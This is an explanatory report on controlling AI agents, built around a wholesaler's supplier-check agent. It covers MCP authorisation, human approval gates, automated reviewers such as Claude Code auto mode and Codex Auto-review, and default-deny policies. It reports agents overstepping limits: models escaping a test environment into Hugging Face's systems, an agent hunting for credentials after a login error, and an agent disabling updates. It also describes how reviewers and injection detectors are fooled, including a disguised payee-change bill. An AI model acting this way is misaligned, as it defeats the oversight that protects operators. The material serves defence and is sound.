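How quickly withdrawing access takes effect depends on the token's lifetime. If a buyer's client obtains a token at 08:55 and the administrator removes the buyer at 09:00, an eight-hour token could keep working until 16:55, while a ten-minute token would stop at 09:05. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* argues that companies can now use shorter lifetimes because the client can renew access without interrupting the employee. Under individual consent, a short lifetime can mean that the employee is prompted more often.

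Removing the consent screen also has drawbacks. The screen gave the buyer a chance to notice that an agent was about to gain access to something unexpected. An administrator's mistake also affects everyone in the group, whereas an employee's mistake on the consent screen affected only that employee. The extension connects every approved server at first login, so a buyer who needs only two of the 12 may have an agent that can reach all of them. Administrators can reduce this problem by using smaller groups, but they then have more groups to maintain.

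The extension suits an agent working for a signed-in employee, but not the overnight supplier check, because no employee signs in at one in the morning to start the exchange. For that run, the wholesaler would have to give the agent its own credential, perhaps using SPIFFE. The assertion identifies the buyer and the client application, but it will not necessarily distinguish two agents that run in the same application, so the wholesaler would need its own records to tell them apart.

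### Adoption and the July 2026 revision

Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. On the client side, Anthropic added it to its Claude products in beta for Team and Enterprise customers, and Microsoft added it to Visual Studio Code. Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase supported it on their servers at launch, and Slack was working on it. Anthropic names HubSpot, Ramp and Webflow among the customers rolling it out, and quotes an IT engineer whose company connected 2,000 employees without requiring extra steps from them.

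The supplier chose these testimonials, which describe easier setup and don't compare misuse or data leaks before and after adoption. The servers on the launch list are mostly workplace tools in which a company keeps its own documents, tasks and designs. A company-records service differs because its owner would have to accept assertions from many customers' identity providers. If the owner declined, the wholesaler could run its own MCP server in front of the records service and use the extension to decide which employees' agents may reach that server. The wholesaler's server would still need an ordinary credential for the records service. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* describes the rollout as meaningful but partial, since both the identity provider and the server must support the extension, and organisations without that support need a fallback.

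The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 gave the extension a defined place alongside the main specification. It also made six changes to authorisation:

- When an authorisation response names the server that issued it, the client must check that name. This makes it harder for a malicious server to pass itself off as another one.
- A client must not reuse its registered credentials with a different authorisation server.
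- A client that registers automatically must state whether it is a web application or one installed on a device.
- The specification explains how a client asks for a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens without another sign-in.
- A client that needs additional permissions asks for them together with those it already had.
- The specification gives clearer directions for finding the authorisation server responsible for a tool.

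The rules on refresh tokens and additional permissions matter most for long tasks. If the supplier-check agent starts with basic lookups and needs a detailed credit report two hours later, its client can ask for a token that covers both. That avoids repeating the earlier steps, but permissions accumulate, and the new token covers more than the next call requires. The wholesaler can limit the effect by making tokens expire quickly and requiring approval before the client adds a permission that costs money.

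The revision also began to phase out a method in which an authorisation server issues an identifier to any client that registers. Under the preferred method, the identifier is a web address where the client's maker publishes a description of the software, so the records company could accept clients from domains it trusts and refuse others. Descope explains that servers may now prompt a user only while handling a request from that user's client, which blocks one method of phishing.

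In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, written for the Agentic AI Foundation, Tabata (2026) argues that none of this required new concepts. OAuth specialists had dealt with long-running tasks, several authorisation servers and step-by-step increases in permission well before agents appeared. Tabata concludes that organisations should apply their established identity practices consistently and do not need a fundamentally new model. The argument is persuasive for connections, but it leaves open what an agent does once connected, which is where agents differ most from ordinary software.

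### Approving a connection but not each query

Critics of the identity approach concentrate on this gap. Enterprise-Managed Authorization decides whether a user may connect a client to a server, and with what permissions. As InfoQ reports, it does not inspect traffic after the token is issued, and its guide warns that it does not authorise individual actions. If the records server also offers a plain-language search and the administrator has enabled it, the same token would let a buyer's agent ask for a supplier's latest accounts or ask the earlier question that revealed the £400,000 order due in March.

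Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the identity layer to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it. Flanagan, who works on identity standards, likewise observes that knowing which software made a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it. A reader commenting on the NIST post goes further, arguing that a task can drift from what the user originally permitted even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid, because an agent can change tools, delegate work or find another data source partway through.

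Supporters reply that finer rules can be built on the identity system, and that the tools for doing so are arriving. The NIST post points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a client request a more specific permission. The wholesaler's client might request a lookup of one named company, for example, where an ordinary token would allow lookups of any company. The post also cites AuthZEN, a standard way for software to check with a separate policy service whether to allow a request. Limits on individual calls could use either mechanism, but both depend on reliable information about which agent is making the request and for whom. A rule that only the supplier-check agent may order credit reports can't be enforced if three other agents share its credential.

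This reply works best where a rule can refer to something definite, such as a company number, a price or a destination. The question about the March order is harder, because a policy service could confirm that an approved agent sent it to an approved source for an approved buyer, but would still need some way to detect that the wording reveals confidential plans.

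## The case for low-risk use and human approval

A purchasing manager who read the question about the March order before it left the company would notice that it revealed the wholesaler's plans. Six cyber security agencies want people to make such judgements, and want organisations to give AI agents work that seldom requires them. The Australian Signals Directorate published the agencies' joint guidance on 1 May 2026 with two US agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

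The agencies advise organisations to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and have people approve high-impact actions. They also recommend widening access in stages and checking whether a task needs an agent at all. For example, the wholesaler could keep the fixed program for its 2,000 nightly lookups and use the agent only for suppliers whose results look worrying.

### Why the agencies advise caution

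An agent may reach its goal in an unwanted way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Testing may not reveal such behaviour, because small changes in wording can alter the results and an agent may act differently when it is being tested. After a failure, long logs and chains of agents make the cause hard to find. Until testing methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency.

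In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice after an incident at OpenAI. The company had given several models a test of hacking ability. To get the solution, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet from their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. OpenAI had deliberately left off its normal deployment safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary business agent would do this. But it shows that a capable agent may work around a restriction that blocks its goal.

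In the agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker uses an agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The problem begins with ordinary decisions to grant the agent broad access to reduce friction and to check its permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. A narrower task would have kept the agent away from payments, a later review might have caught the excess access, and an approval step would have required a person to approve each payment. The scenario is hypothetical, so it illustrates how failures can combine but not how common they are.

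Agents restricted to low-risk tasks still need human approval for high-impact actions, because a low-risk task can lead to one. For example, a supplier check is fairly harmless until the agent decides to suspend an order.

The agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval, and should classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of actions that may need a checkpoint are system resets, the deletion of critical records and network egress (sending data out of the organisation's network). Every query to the records service is network egress, and a checkpoint on each one would make the agent useless. But the agencies recommend checkpoints where an error would have serious consequences, and sending a routine company number carries less risk than sending a question about an order.

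### How an approval gate works

An approval gate is software that holds an agent's proposed action until an authorised person answers. If the supplier-check agent wanted a detailed credit report, the gate could work like this:

1. The agent proposes a complete call: one report on one named packaging supplier, at a price of up to £40.
2. The gate, which runs outside the language model, compares the call with the wholesaler's rules and pauses it. The agent has no credential with which to place the order itself.
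3. The purchasing manager sees the destination, the data that will leave the company, the purpose and the effect, including the cost and whether the wholesaler can cancel.
4. The manager approves or refuses. If nobody answers by the deadline, the gate refuses.
5. After an approval, the gate sends exactly the call that the manager saw, once. If the agent changes the supplier, the data or the price limit, it needs a new approval.

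The gate can read the destination and the data from the call, but the purpose comes from the agent. A prompt injection could make the agent give a convincing but false reason, so the manager should judge the request mainly by what will be sent and where.

The agencies recommend just-in-time credentials, issued only when needed, for high-impact actions, and cryptographic signatures on authorised commands. The wholesaler could use both to tie an approval to one call. It should also test that a refusal stops the call.

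Telling an agent in its prompt to ask before buying anything does not enforce human approval, because the agent might ignore the instruction. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this point in advice on agents in August 2026. According to the news site digit.fyi, the NCSC told organisations to combine prompts with technical and operational controls.

### Approving a plan, a session or a single call

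The manager could also approve more than one call at a time.

| Approval covers | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | Check the supplier's parent company, search the news, then buy one credit report | The manager sees how the steps fit together | Later queries depend on earlier answers, so their exact content is unknown |
| A session | Buy reports on current suppliers until 5 p.m., up to £200 in total | Few interruptions | If a web page misleads the agent at 2 p.m., the approval still applies |
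| A single call | Buy this report on this supplier for up to £40 | The manager sees exactly what will happen | Slow, and a series of harmless calls may reveal something together |

Plan approval suits an investigation of one troubled supplier, because the manager can object to the whole line of enquiry before it starts. The gate should then compare each call with the plan and stop any that depart from it. Session approval is reasonable for cheap, repetitive calls with a fixed format. Calls that cost significant sums or disclose confidential information need individual approval, even if they are in an approved plan.

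### Three levels for the supplier check

The wholesaler can sort the agent's queries into three levels, using facts that software can read from each call. If the agent chose the level itself, an instruction hidden in a web page could cause it to label a dangerous query as routine.

| Level | Queries | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runs freely | Lookup by company number of a current supplier, or of a parent company named in its record; news search that contains only a current supplier's name; all within nightly limits | The wholesaler reviewed these disclosures at sign-off |
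| Needs the purchasing manager | Paid credit report; lookup of a company that is not yet a supplier; any question in the agent's own words to an approved source | The query costs money or may reveal plans |
| Forbidden | Any query containing purchase prices, bank details or order dates; any query to a source without sign-off; any credit check on a private individual | The possible harm is too great for a quick decision |

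The manager cannot approve a forbidden query. The wholesaler would have to repeat the sign-off process to permit one. This rule also protects the manager, since a buyer who urgently needs an answer may press for an exception.

Some calls will not clearly belong to any level. For example, a parent company might be in a country whose register uses a different numbering system, so the gate cannot match it to the supplier's record. The agencies advise that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, so the gate should send this lookup to the manager. If such cases recur, the wholesaler can write a rule for them.

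Lookups that need no approval still need a limit on their total number. One lookup of a packaging supplier discloses almost nothing, but if the agent makes thirty in a week, the records company may infer that the wholesaler is worried about the supplier.

### PegasusAI Studio and read-only actions

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform on which scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. The platform has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent answers questions and proposes changes that the user carries out. At "approve", the default, it can edit files in the user's project folders and run commands, but the user must confirm changes elsewhere and every submission of a computation. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The developers have not yet moved any class of action to autopilot.

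Two of the rules came from experience with the platform. The agent must ask before it writes outside the project folders, because it could otherwise edit the file that sets its own permissions. It must also ask before each submission, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

In one case, a user was reconstructing images of the black hole in the galaxy M87, and two runs failed because some of the packaged software was missing. The agent found the cause in the failure records, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the computation. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two prompts. Approval seems not to have slowed the work much. But Thareja and colleagues chose the cases themselves, and the platform's users have mainly been its developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying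 software. The cases also include no harmful action that a user refused, so they do not show whether requiring approval would prevent one.

Studio lets agents read logs, inspect events and query documentation without approval, which keeps fault-finding fast. This is sensible in Studio because agents mostly read about the user's own computations, and they run with the user's privileges, so they cannot see anything the user could not.

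The same exemption would be unsafe for the supplier check, where reading means sending a query to another company. A rule that covered only calls that change something would let through the question about the March order. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* puts external communication in the same risk category as changing files or settings. The wholesaler should likewise apply its gate to anything sent outside the company and exempt only internal reads.

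One of Studio's own examples supports this. A user asked the agent to collect 30 days of river-flow data from five US government gauges, an external source. The query needed confirmation because it ran as part of a submitted computation. If the agent could have made the same query directly as a read-only action, the exemption might have allowed it without confirmation. That would matter if the query involved a confidential supplier list, though hardly at all for public river data.

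### Widening access in stages

The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and independence step by step, and reducing them after failures. In the first month, the wholesaler might have the agent only propose queries, while buyers decide which to run. In the second month, the agent could make free-level lookups for 100 suppliers with which the wholesaler spends little. If that went well, the operations director could extend the lookups to all 2,000 suppliers and add news searches.

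The director needs criteria for each stage, such as how many forbidden queries the gate blocked and how many of the agent's warnings about suppliers proved correct. The director should also set conditions for returning the agent to the previous stage. An attempt to send purchase prices outside the organisation could trigger this automatically, as could a new version of the agent's language model.

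A month without incidents is limited evidence of safety, since it may be that no supplier failed and no attacker tried anything. The wholesaler can learn more by putting hidden instructions on a test website and checking whether the agent obeys them. A high approval rate is ambiguous, as it is for change boards.

Thareja and colleagues take a similar approach to autonomy. Studio records whether a user asked the agent about a failed computation, whether a later run succeeded, and whether the user thought the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. These records should eventually show which actions the agent performs reliably without correction, but the developers had no user feedback to evaluate when they described the system.

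One person must remain accountable as an agent's access grows. Digit.fyi reports that, in the NCSC's summary of the joint guidance, this responsibility covers both the decision to deploy an agent and the access it receives. At the wholesaler, the operations director would sign off each stage, and the purchasing manager would answer only individual requests.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European Union law requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely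 too much on what a machine produces.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Its closest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The article applies only to high-risk systems and has not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the current start dates after delays to technical standards and national enforcement bodies. Systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act must comply from 2 December 2027, and those that are high-risk under the product-safety laws in Annex I must comply from 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date will generally have to comply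 only if its design later changes significantly.

The supplier check would normally fall outside the article because most suppliers are companies. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the relevant entry in Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, so a supplier who trades as an individual could bring the check within it. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, which discusses the European Commission's draft guidelines, notes that classification depends mainly on the provider's stated purpose, and that one high-risk use within a broad purpose makes the whole system high-risk. The wholesaler therefore has a legal reason, as well as a privacy reason, to forbid credit checks on individuals and to exclude them from the agent's stated purpose.

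### The objection from speed and volume

Critics of human approval point out that agents act too quickly for people to keep up. One night of supplier checks, for example, takes 83 hours to review. The NCSC itself warns that problems are harder to spot when actions happen faster than people can review them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

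Supporters reply that only consequential actions need a person's approval. If one in 200 of the agent's 10,000 nightly calls needed approval from the purchasing manager, the manager would receive 50 requests a night, which would take an hour and forty minutes at two minutes each. The requests could wait until morning while the agent carried on with other suppliers. For the remaining calls, people could monitor the agent and intervene when necessary, which the NCSC calls "human-on-the-loop" in its August advice. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC also urged organisations to use sandboxing and tight access controls.

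The reply depends on the gate sorting calls correctly, because nobody reviews a dangerous query that it misclassifies as routine. It also assumes that the manager will read all 50 requests carefully rather than click "allow" out of habit.

Questions in the agent's own words are the hardest to sort. If the agent asked one such question about each of 200 suppliers, the manager would have another 200 requests to review, and the reviews would take more than eight hours in all. The wholesaler could reduce the number of requests by giving the agent question templates, such as a request for recent news about a named company. But templates cannot cover every unusual problem, and the wholesaler adopted the agent partly to investigate such problems.

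## The case for an automated reviewer

A second language model could read those 200 questions overnight without tiring. Supporters of automated review want a separate model to allow or block most of an agent's proposed actions, so that people decide only the few it cannot settle.

The argument for an automated reviewer starts with how people treat approval prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Like NIST, Anthropic worries that frequent prompts make people careless. As with change boards, a high approval rate doesn't prove this, but some users also look for ways to avoid the prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of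 users inside OpenAI let its coding agent, Codex, run any command that begins with "python" without approval. This allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data out.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode, which Anthropic released for Claude Code in March 2026, is the best-documented automated reviewer. Its designers considered four causes of harmful actions: an agent that goes further than its user wanted, an honest mistake, a prompt injection, and a model that pursues its own goal. They tuned the reviewer to the first two because Anthropic had examples of both. In one example, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. The supplier-check agent might do the same with the forgotten key in the shared folder.

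Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the current order of steps:

1. **Permission rules.** Claude Code compares the action with rules that the user or the organisation has written. A "deny" rule blocks it, an "ask" rule prompts a person, and an "allow" rule normally lets it run without review. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to run any code, such as one for every Python command.
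2. **Exempt actions.** Most file reads run without review, as do most edits inside the project folder, which developers can check and undo later.
3. **First check.** Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including web requests and calls to outside tools. The reviewer gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to block if in doubt.
4. **Second check.** If the first answer is to block, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason before it decides. This step clears most false alarms, and the slower reasoning costs nothing on the many actions that pass the first check.
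5. **Refusal.** A blocked action does not run. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without trying to get round the block.

If the reviewer returns no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Organisations cannot change these thresholds. The pause limits how long a compromised agent can keep trying variations of a forbidden action, but it requires someone to be there to answer the prompts. In an unattended run, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on with other work. The overnight supplier check could finish with some suppliers unchecked, so the wholesaler should have the agent list them for the morning.

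When the main agent delegates a task, the reviewer checks the instruction before the subagent starts, because the subagent will treat it as if the user had written it. The reviewer also checks the subagent's work at the end, in case a web page misled the subagent. If the result looks suspicious, the reviewer only attaches a warning, and the main agent still receives the result.

### What the reviewer reads

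Auto mode's reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's proposed and earlier calls, and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. Anthropic also withholds the results of the agent's calls because they may contain prompt injections.

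In the earlier example of a supplier's website that tries to extract confidential prices, the reviewer receives the buyer's request to check the supplier and a proposed web request containing the prices. It has reason to block the web request because the two don't match, and it never reads the website's hidden instruction. A separate program scans incoming material and warns the agent about text that looks like an injection.

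The drawback is that the reviewer often cannot tell where a piece of information came from. If the agent includes the figure £400,000 in a question, the reviewer cannot check whether the agent is leaking it from the purchasing database or repeating it from a published news story, which would be harmless.

Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. When the reviewer also received the agent's explanations and the results, it did worse on the test of overreaching actions. When it received only the calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

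### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI made a different choice for Codex, which works in a sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer, itself a Codex agent, takes the user's place only when an action would otherwise need approval. Such actions include network requests that the sandbox blocks, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. Auto-review doesn't give Codex any additional permissions.

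This reviewer receives relevant results and the agent's visible updates, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can occasionally look up missing facts. It could therefore see that the £400,000 came from the purchasing database. But the same access exposes it to text from a hostile web page and to the agent's account of events.

Codex stops work on a user message if, during that work, its reviewer refuses three requests in a row or ten of the last fifty. The user can approve one refused action for a single retry. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can refuse it again if the organisation's policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

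Trębacz and colleagues report that in an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Of the seven refusals, four led the agent to a safer method and three led it to stop and ask the user. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreaching.

The sandbox keeps the number of reviews low, but the reviewer doesn't check anything the sandbox already permits. If the wholesaler opened the sandbox to the records service to make routine lookups run smoothly, the question about the March order could go to the same address without review.

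### Writing trust boundaries for the supplier check

An organisation needs to tell its automated reviewer which destinations to trust. By default, auto mode's reviewer trusts only the agent's working folder and the code repositories already connected to it. Organisations add other destinations by describing them in ordinary sentences, which Anthropic suggests writing as if for a new engineer. If the wholesaler ran its supplier-check agent on Claude Code, it might write the following rules.

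| Setting | Effect | Entry for the supplier check |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Describes trusted places and sensitive data | The company-records service may receive the company numbers of current suppliers and their parent companies, and nothing else from our purchasing records |
| Soft deny | Blocks, unless an exception or the user's specific request covers the action | Do not send questions in the agent's own words to outside sources |
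| Allow | Makes an exception to a soft deny | A news search may contain a current supplier's name and no other company information |
| Hard deny | Blocks even if the user asks | Never send purchase prices, bank details or order dates outside the company |

By default, auto mode allows data to go to destinations that the organisation lists as trusted. If the environment entry said only that the records service was trusted, the reviewer might let the question about the March order through. Read-only web requests are also allowed by default, although a separate rule blocks sending sensitive data to outside addresses. The wholesaler should therefore state in the entry what each source may receive.

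A soft deny is weaker than the purchasing manager's approval. Any user can clear it by describing the exact action, so a sales clerk who dictated a question for the records service could get the question sent. A developer can also add a personal exception that overrides the organisation's soft deny. An "ask" rule would force a prompt for a paid credit report, but the wholesaler would still have to make sure the prompt reached the purchasing manager and not the clerk.

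A hard deny applies whatever the user wants, but a model still has to recognise that an action falls under it. If the agent wrote "before spring" instead of "in March", the reviewer might not treat the phrase as an order date. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the permission system, which applies before the reviewer sees the action. The wholesaler could use one to block the tool for credit checks on private individuals. Because the rule blocks a tool by name, it could not catch a revealing question sent through a permitted tool.

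Users can also set limits in conversation. If a buyer tells the agent not to contact a supplier's bank, the reviewer blocks any attempt to contact it until the buyer lifts the restriction. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the message containing the restriction and so the restriction itself.

### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The table shows how often the reviewer made a mistake after the first check alone and after both checks.

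| Test set | Mistake | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from employees' sessions | Blocks a harmless call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses a leak | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check makes auto mode usable, since without it roughly one harmless call in twelve would fail. But it also reverses some correct refusals, so the reviewer misses 17% of real overreaching actions instead of 6.6%. If all 10,000 of the supplier-check agent's nightly calls went to the reviewer and the same 0.4% rate of wrongly blocked harmless calls applied, it would wrongly block about 40, which is twice the session limit. Adding allow rules for routine lookups would keep most of those calls away from the reviewer.

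The 17% is the share of overreaching actions that got through, not a share of all actions. The estimate is imprecise because it represents about nine actions out of 52, which is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set omits any that nobody noticed.

The synthetic leaks included posting sensitive data to outside addresses and hiding credentials in URLs, often in disguised form. They are the closest match to the wholesaler's problem, but a password is probably easier to recognise than a question that reveals a purchasing plan.

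In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects.

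A buyer could easily cause the same error by writing, "Find out whether the packaging supplier is safe before we place the £400,000 order in March." The buyer mentions the order to explain the urgency, but the reviewer might treat this as permission to mention the order to the records service. The hard deny on order dates helps here because it applies whether or not the buyer consents.

These results describe an earlier version of the reviewer. The March tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Claude Code requests a review itself, the request now goes to Sonnet 5 by default, though an organisation can choose another model. In many other sessions, Anthropic's servers carry out the review and the organisation cannot choose the model. Anthropic has also added rules about where different kinds of confidential data may go, and has since published comparisons with human approvers and outside tests,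 which favour auto mode. The wholesaler should treat a new reviewer as a change to the system, as it should a new version of the agent's own model.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview on its Team plan, then made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Enterprise customers and those who pay for direct access to Anthropic's models still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

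That period lasted about six weeks. On 28 September, Anthropic extended the default to every plan and provider for sessions that a person starts in a terminal or in the Visual Studio Code editor, except for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Administrators can choose a different default or turn auto mode off. Since mid-October, scripted runs have started in manual mode unless someone selects another mode, so the overnight supplier check would have an automated reviewer only if the wholesaler chose one.

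Anthropic's other applications differ. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team customers, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before making the same change for them. Staff at Enterprise customers may already have the option. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* states that members can choose to have actions approved automatically in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, unless their organisation turns the setting off.

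A company that never discussed automated review may therefore be using it because of a software update. The wholesaler's sign-off record should name the permission mode, and an administrator should lock that mode in the central settings so a later update can't change it.

### A fallible model with the power to approve

One objection is that a model that makes mistakes grants approvals and cannot be held accountable for them. The reviewer and the agent may also share weaknesses, because in each of the two products one company trains both. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They add that an agent deliberately hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

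Supporters reply that the reviewer is one layer among several. Permission rules apply before it, a sandbox can limit the damage if it makes a mistake, and repeated refusals bring in a person. Anthropic compares auto mode mainly with running an agent with no checks, and accepts that it may be worse than having someone read every request carefully. The company says auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it still advised people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

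This advice does not fully fit the supplier check, because a query changes nothing in production but nobody can take it back. The reviewer could reasonably handle news searches and mildly revealing questions, which are too numerous for the purchasing manager to review. The manager should keep deciding on paid reports and suspended orders. The wholesaler can protect order dates and purchase prices without relying on either of them by giving the agent access to those fields only when a task requires it.

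## The case for fixed rules and isolation

Supporters of fixed rules want as many limits as possible to hold whatever the agent or its reviewer decides. For example, an agent cannot leak an order date it never receives. Ordinary code outside the language model enforces the limits and gives the same answer to the same request every time. A web page may persuade an agent, or a model reviewing the agent, that a rule doesn't apply, but it cannot change the result when a program compares a destination with a list.

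Tests of detection software give this view some support. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewrites a prompt injection over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. PIGuard, a small model trained to recognise injections, stopped every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. One was a bill with a notice that the payee's account had changed. No sentence in it read like an instruction, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker. A rule that account numbers must come from the payer's own records would have stopped the payment even if nothing had detected the attack. PIGuard is much simpler than the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex, and it screens incoming text, not proposed actions, so the 28% figure does not carry over to them.

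### Four mechanisms

Zhou and Zhang sort recent research into four families: writing or deriving policies, identity and delegation, checks on actions and resources, and information-flow control. Four mechanisms from these families are most directly relevant to an agent that queries an outside source.

| Mechanism | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound proxy with an allowlist | The destination, and the content if the proxy decrypts traffic | Where the content came from |
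| Policy check on each call | The tool and its arguments | What the tool does afterwards |
| Credential broker | The exact request and the reply | Whether someone misled the agent into asking |
| Information-flow control | The origin of each value and the restrictions on it | Facts that a query reveals without containing them |

An outbound proxy is a server that forwards the agent's requests only to hosts on an allowlist. The network administrator closes every other route, so all of the agent's traffic must pass through the proxy. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can read the host's name but not the page address or the content. It would forward the question about the March order because the records service is an approved host. If the agent may also read all 2,000 suppliers' websites, the allowlist contains 2,000 hosts whose owners can read the address of every page the agent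 requests from them, including any prices written into it.

A proxy that works with whole web requests can apply finer rules. ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use a browser, matches requests to actions such as making a purchase and blocks outgoing traffic by default. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports that ceLLMate blocked all 12 simulated injections in its developers' tests and added 7–15% to response times. Codex can hold network requests for approval, while Claude Code's auto mode allows read-only web requests by default.

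A call-level policy check runs between the agent and its tools and compares each proposed call with written rules. It could block the question about the March order because the rules permit a company number but no free text. In Uchibeke's example, an agent with a limit of $100 per payment tries to pay $500. A sandbox would allow the payment because the destination is permitted, but a call-level check would block it. However, the check depends on an accurate description of the tool. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool could start forwarding data to another company without any change to its name or arguments. They propose "effect contracts" that list the data a tool may send, who may receive it and what changes the tool may make. Developers would update these contracts whenever the tool changes.

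A credential broker keeps the records service's credential and makes the call on the agent's behalf. The agent requests a lookup and receives the answer without ever holding the credential, so a prompt injection cannot make the agent reveal it. In SUDP, one of the systems in the survey, the user approves a standard description of an operation, and the software holding the credentials carries out only an operation that matches that description.

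A broker also helps when a credential permits more than the policy does. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential for sending any mail. The mail service could then accept a message to Bob even though it checked the credential correctly. Their general condition is that the credentials and checks must allow only effects that the approved policy allows. If the records company sells only a credential that covers both single lookups and bulk downloads, the wholesaler's broker can offer the agent only single lookups. The broker has no control over the forgotten credit-scoring key in the shared folder, so the wholesaler would need the proxy to block the route to that service.

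Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as the agent uses it. One label records where a value came from, and another records who may receive it. If the agent takes the £400,000 figure from the purchasing database and puts it in a question, the question inherits the database's restriction and the system blocks it. If the figure came from a published news story, the system lets the question through. Auto mode's reviewer often cannot tell these two cases apart.

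The labels also have to cover the buyer's own messages. A buyer who mentions the March order is a trustworthy source of instructions, but the message still contains confidential information. The wholesaler also needs a declassification rule, which sets out what data can be released. Without one, the system would block every lookup, because company numbers come from the same database as purchase prices.

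Labels on values don't cover what a query reveals by being sent. Suppose the agent buys a credit report only when an order exceeds £100,000. The request contains only a company number, but the records company could learn from it that a large order is coming. Limiting the number and type of queries would reduce this disclosure but could not remove it.

### The supplier check as a default-deny policy

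A default-deny policy refuses everything that it does not explicitly allow. For lookups at the records service, the wholesaler could write the following:

```
default: deny

allow company_lookup when
  host:             records.example
  method:           GET (read only)
  fields sent:      company_number, and nothing else
  source of number: purchasing database, or the parent-company
                    field of an earlier lookup
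  daily limit:      3,000 lookups, counted across all copies
  expires:          30 June 2027
```

Three queries show how the policy works.

| Proposed query | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the packaging supplier, using its number from the purchasing database; 1,212th lookup of the day | Allow | Every condition holds |
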